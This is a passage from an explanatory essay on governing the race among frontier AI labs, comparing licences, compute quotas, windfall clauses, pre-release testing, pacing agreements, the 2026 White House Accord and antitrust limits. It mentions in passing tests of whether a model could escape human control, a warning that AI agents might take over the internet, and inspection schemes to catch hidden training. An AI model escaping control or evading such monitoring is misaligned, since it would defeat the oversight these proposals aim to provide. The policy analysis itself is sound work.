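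The three licence winners would still compete for customers, so each would have a reason to release first. A licence that expired after a year would add another reason to hurry, as short oil leases did. Selling one permanent licence would end the race but create a monopoly, and a monopolist that ignores harm to outsiders can also release too early.

A lottery like Oklahoma's 1901 land lottery would give small companies a chance at a licence, but few could afford to use one. If the winners could sell their licences, the large companies would probably end up with them anyway.

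Neither idea has much support in the debate about frontier AI. Haddock objected that a government can't auction inventions nobody has thought of yet. That is less of a problem here, because a government can define a training run by its size without knowing what the model will do. It would be harder to decide how many licences to sell.

### Limits on computing power

In a 2023 essay for *TIME*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for governments to cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model and to lower the cap over time. Sara Hooker, also an AI researcher, objected to relying on such thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), because the link between computing power and risk is uncertain and keeps changing.

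Capping the computing power used in each training run would be like limiting the length of fishing boats. Companies would spend more on whatever the rule left out, such as better data or letting a model compute for longer before it answers. A quota on a company's total computing power would be harder to avoid.

Catch shares worked because a fishing crew with a quota could wait without losing its fish. Even with a computing quota, an AI company could still lose customers to a rival that released first. It would have a reason to rush despite its quota, like the king crab crews who hurried to reach another fishery.

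A quota would also have to be strict. In Gan's model, cutting the share of computing power that labs spend on capability research from 50 to 25 percent lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to only 22. The effect is small because the labs' total computing power keeps growing, and because a lab with a quarter as much computing power still works half as fast.

Inspectors would need to know how companies used their chips. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model in training, which inspectors could check against the company's account of the training run. This would require a record of who owns the chips, and companies would have to let inspectors examine the chips.

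### Sharing the work or the profits

Unitization slowed oil production by giving every owner a share of the proceeds, whichever well the oil came from. OpenAI made a much looser promise in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The charter defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The promise might apply, for example, if the project had a better than even chance of succeeding within two years.

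A leading company that trusted this promise could slow down without fearing that OpenAI would overtake it. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safe enough and close enough to success. The charter also guaranteed OpenAI nothing in return for stopping, whereas an oil company that closed its wells for a unit still got paid.

Timing helps explain why OpenAI could make such a promise. Oil companies found it easiest to pool a field before they drilled, when nobody knew whose lease was best. In 2018 OpenAI had no major product and no company had a clear lead. Today each company knows a lot about its own prospects, and one that expects to win would demand a larger share of any joint project.

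The windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, is a promise by AI companies to donate part of any extraordinarily large profits. Its main aim was to spread the benefits of AI, but it would also give companies less reason to race by shrinking the prize for winning. In Gan's main example, if the prize shrank by two thirds, racing labs would cut the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50 to about 8 percent, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 percent.

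That would be a large sacrifice. The clause applies only to profits far larger than any AI company makes now, so it would not reduce the reward for releasing an ordinary model a month before a rival. A company would also need a contract its shareholders could not later undo.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggested a cautious public project as another way to pool resources. Unless it attracted staff and computing power from private companies, those companies would keep racing alongside it.

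### Testing before release

Grid operators reduced the race for places in the queue by assigning them based on whether a project was ready instead of when its developer had applied. A government could similarly let companies release a frontier model only after it passed a safety test. Companies would still benefit from finishing first, but they could not do so by leaving the model unsafe.

Washington considered several versions of this in June 2026. An executive order set up voluntary testing before release, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI then proposed making the tests compulsory, and Anthropic published its own plan eight days later. In an accompanying essay, Amodei argued that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had shown that AI could threaten banks and critical infrastructure.

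| | Executive order | OpenAI's proposal | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies submit models for testing? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can the government stop a release? | No | No | Yes, and it can reverse one |

Under OpenAI's plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal agency, would test each frontier model. If CAISI missed a deadline, the company could release the model anyway. Khan points out that the test would matter only if CAISI had enough staff and equipment to meet its deadlines. Anthropic modelled its plan on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft.

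Khan's broader objection is that any such test would lack an agreed way to measure whether a model could escape human control or how far AI is speeding up its own development. OpenAI's plan left CAISI to develop the methods later, with the companies it would be testing. The plan would also override state laws on the same risks, and Khan warns that those laws could disappear years before the federal system was working.

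A test could even start a new race if the agency took models in order of arrival. Suppose the agency tests one model at a time and needs 30 days for each. If three companies apply in the same week, the last waits 60 days longer than the first. If the market share a model could win halves every twelve weeks, the last company would lose about 39 percent of its potential share during those 60 days. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to submit unfinished models to hold a place in line. The agency could avoid this by testing models in groups and releasing the results together, or by rejecting any model that was clearly unfinished.

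### Agreeing on a common pace

By the summer of 2026, many people inside the leading companies wanted a way to slow AI development itself. On July 28, employees published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

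The statement had 1,134 signatures at first and 1,324 within days. The signers included Amodei and his Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. Willison (2026) also lists Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow down (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

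The signers asked for the means to slow down if it became necessary, not for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Amodei went further in a September 12 essay, calling for companies to slow down at once and warning that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reports that Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, quickly agreed with him. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also voiced support.

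A common pace directly addresses the reason companies give for hurrying, because nobody falls behind if everyone slows down equally. In Gan's model, the result depends heavily on whether the limit covers every lab. The table compares a limit on all three labs in the model with the same limit on only one. The lengths of the takeoff period follow from his formula.

| Most computing power a lab may use for capability research | Takeoff period if all obey | Probability of catastrophe if all obey | Probability if only one obeys |
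|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (labs use 50%) | 18 months | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 28 months | 52% | 68% |
| 5% | 33 months | 40% | 65% |

The probabilities are illustrative, but the gap between the last two columns shows why a company might support a common limit yet refuse to adopt it alone. Even after every lab has agreed to the limit, a lab that secretly speeds up improves its chance of winning the prize, so an agreement needs inspections.

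### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, create an internal team to check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

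The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. But the signers wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

The accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3, the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on the dates below (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

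| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

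The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish and does not require companies to publish the results. It also does not limit how fast companies may develop or release models. Gan points out that turning the accord into law would make the audits compulsory but still leave each company free to choose its own speed.

The audits could still make a later agreement easier. Texas oil regulators needed to know how much each well produced before they could limit production, and auditors with good access could provide similar information about AI development. But an auditor hired to check safety controls may not record how much computing power a company uses for research, and rivals would learn nothing from a confidential report.

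### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. Six days after Amodei's essay, plaintiffs sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally coordinated a slowdown that shortchanged paying subscribers, according to *For once, Big Tech agreed on something* (2026). They cite the chief executives' public statements on September 12 and the employees' statement in July.

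The plaintiffs will have to show that the executives made an agreement and did not just express the same opinion. They may also struggle to show that anyone slowed down, since OpenAI and Anthropic released new models within three weeks of the essay. But the threat of a lawsuit could discourage companies from making a more definite plan.

Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption. One noted that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition.

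Most of the experts preferred guidance from the antitrust agencies. A company can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would challenge it. Some thought a narrow safety agreement could be distinguished from a cartel under existing law. Another doubted that courts are allowed to weigh safety against competition, and cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected engineers' claim that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public.

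The companies could avoid much of this risk if the government set the pace. Competitors may generally lobby together for a law, and obeying it is not a conspiracy. In 1928, the Yates oil producers asked Texas to enforce limits they had already agreed on. Gan argues that regulators should treat limits on research speed differently from agreements on prices, though he does not claim his model proves that an exemption would be harmless.

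### Rivals who do not join

An American limit would not bind developers in China. Amodei has argued that authoritarian countries would keep developing AI if companies in democracies stopped. His September essay therefore called for democracies to agree on safety standards first and then seek coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic also wants the United States to block sales of the most advanced chips to China, which would slow Chinese companies without their consent.

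A country with a lead can slow down for a while even if its rival refuses to. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and cut their speed in half while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The Chinese companies would catch up after a year. The Americans would have taken that year to make six months' progress, which would have given them six extra months for safety research. They would then have to speed up again or fall behind, unless the two governments had reached an agreement by then.

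Fudenberg and Koh think their results about firms may also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, each country might hold back because it expects that racing would lead the other to race too. They mention proposals to support this mutual restraint with threats to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. A country might then attack because it wrongly suspected cheating, so reliable inspection would be even more important.

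Domestic holdouts are easier to deal with. Oklahoma forced reluctant oil owners into a unit once enough others had agreed, and Congress could similarly bind every American developer. Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign the accord, would then have to follow the same rules as the companies that did.

### Checking what companies do

A government can find a large data centre more easily than it can tell what the computers inside are doing. A company could hide capability research by recording it as customer service or safety work, much as fishing crews can hide part of their catch by throwing it overboard. Inspectors would need access to internal records and staff who could explain them.

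Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same access as Anthropic's employees, so that they could check safety procedures and report incidents. Altman said OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access. Such access would help with the problem Fudenberg and Koh identify, in which a company secretly builds a lead before it releases anything. But evaluators would have less power than legally protected inspectors if the company could dismiss them.

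### Protecting the companies already in the lead

Critics suspect the leading companies want rules that would keep competitors out. Berkowitz reports that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of arguing for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* also describes Amodei's fears as convenient for his business.

The concern doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Khan compares the tests and audits in OpenAI's proposal to a tollbooth that a startup would reach just as it was about to join the leaders. A $20 million test would take 0.2 percent of annual revenue from a company earning $10 billion, but 20 percent from one earning $100 million. A quota based on past computing power would be worse, because newcomers would have to buy their share from the companies they hoped to challenge.

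Governments can reduce this advantage. They could pay for the tests themselves or charge companies for them according to revenue. Alaska reserved part of its crab quota for villages, and an AI regulator could reserve computing power for new companies. Each new company would add a competitor, though, so a regulator that wanted both open entry and a slow pace would have to keep the overall limit fixed.

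### The cost of waiting

A slowdown also delays any benefits from AI. In the August 2025 interview *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei said that members of his family had died of diseases that became curable a few years later. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues, however, that safety research takes time, even if AI does most of the work, and that without enough time it could fail completely.

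If advanced AI would save a million lives a year, delaying it by a year would mean a million deaths it could have prevented. A catastrophe that killed everyone would take about 8 billion lives, so the delay would save lives on average if it lowered the chance of that catastrophe by more than one in 8,000. If AI would save ten million lives a year, the delay would have to lower the chance by more than one in 800.

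This calculation favours delay only if the extra time makes AI safer. It also has little bearing on a model that could not cause a catastrophe. A few extra weeks of testing such a model might prevent some fraud or bad medical advice, but users would have to wait those weeks for a better product.
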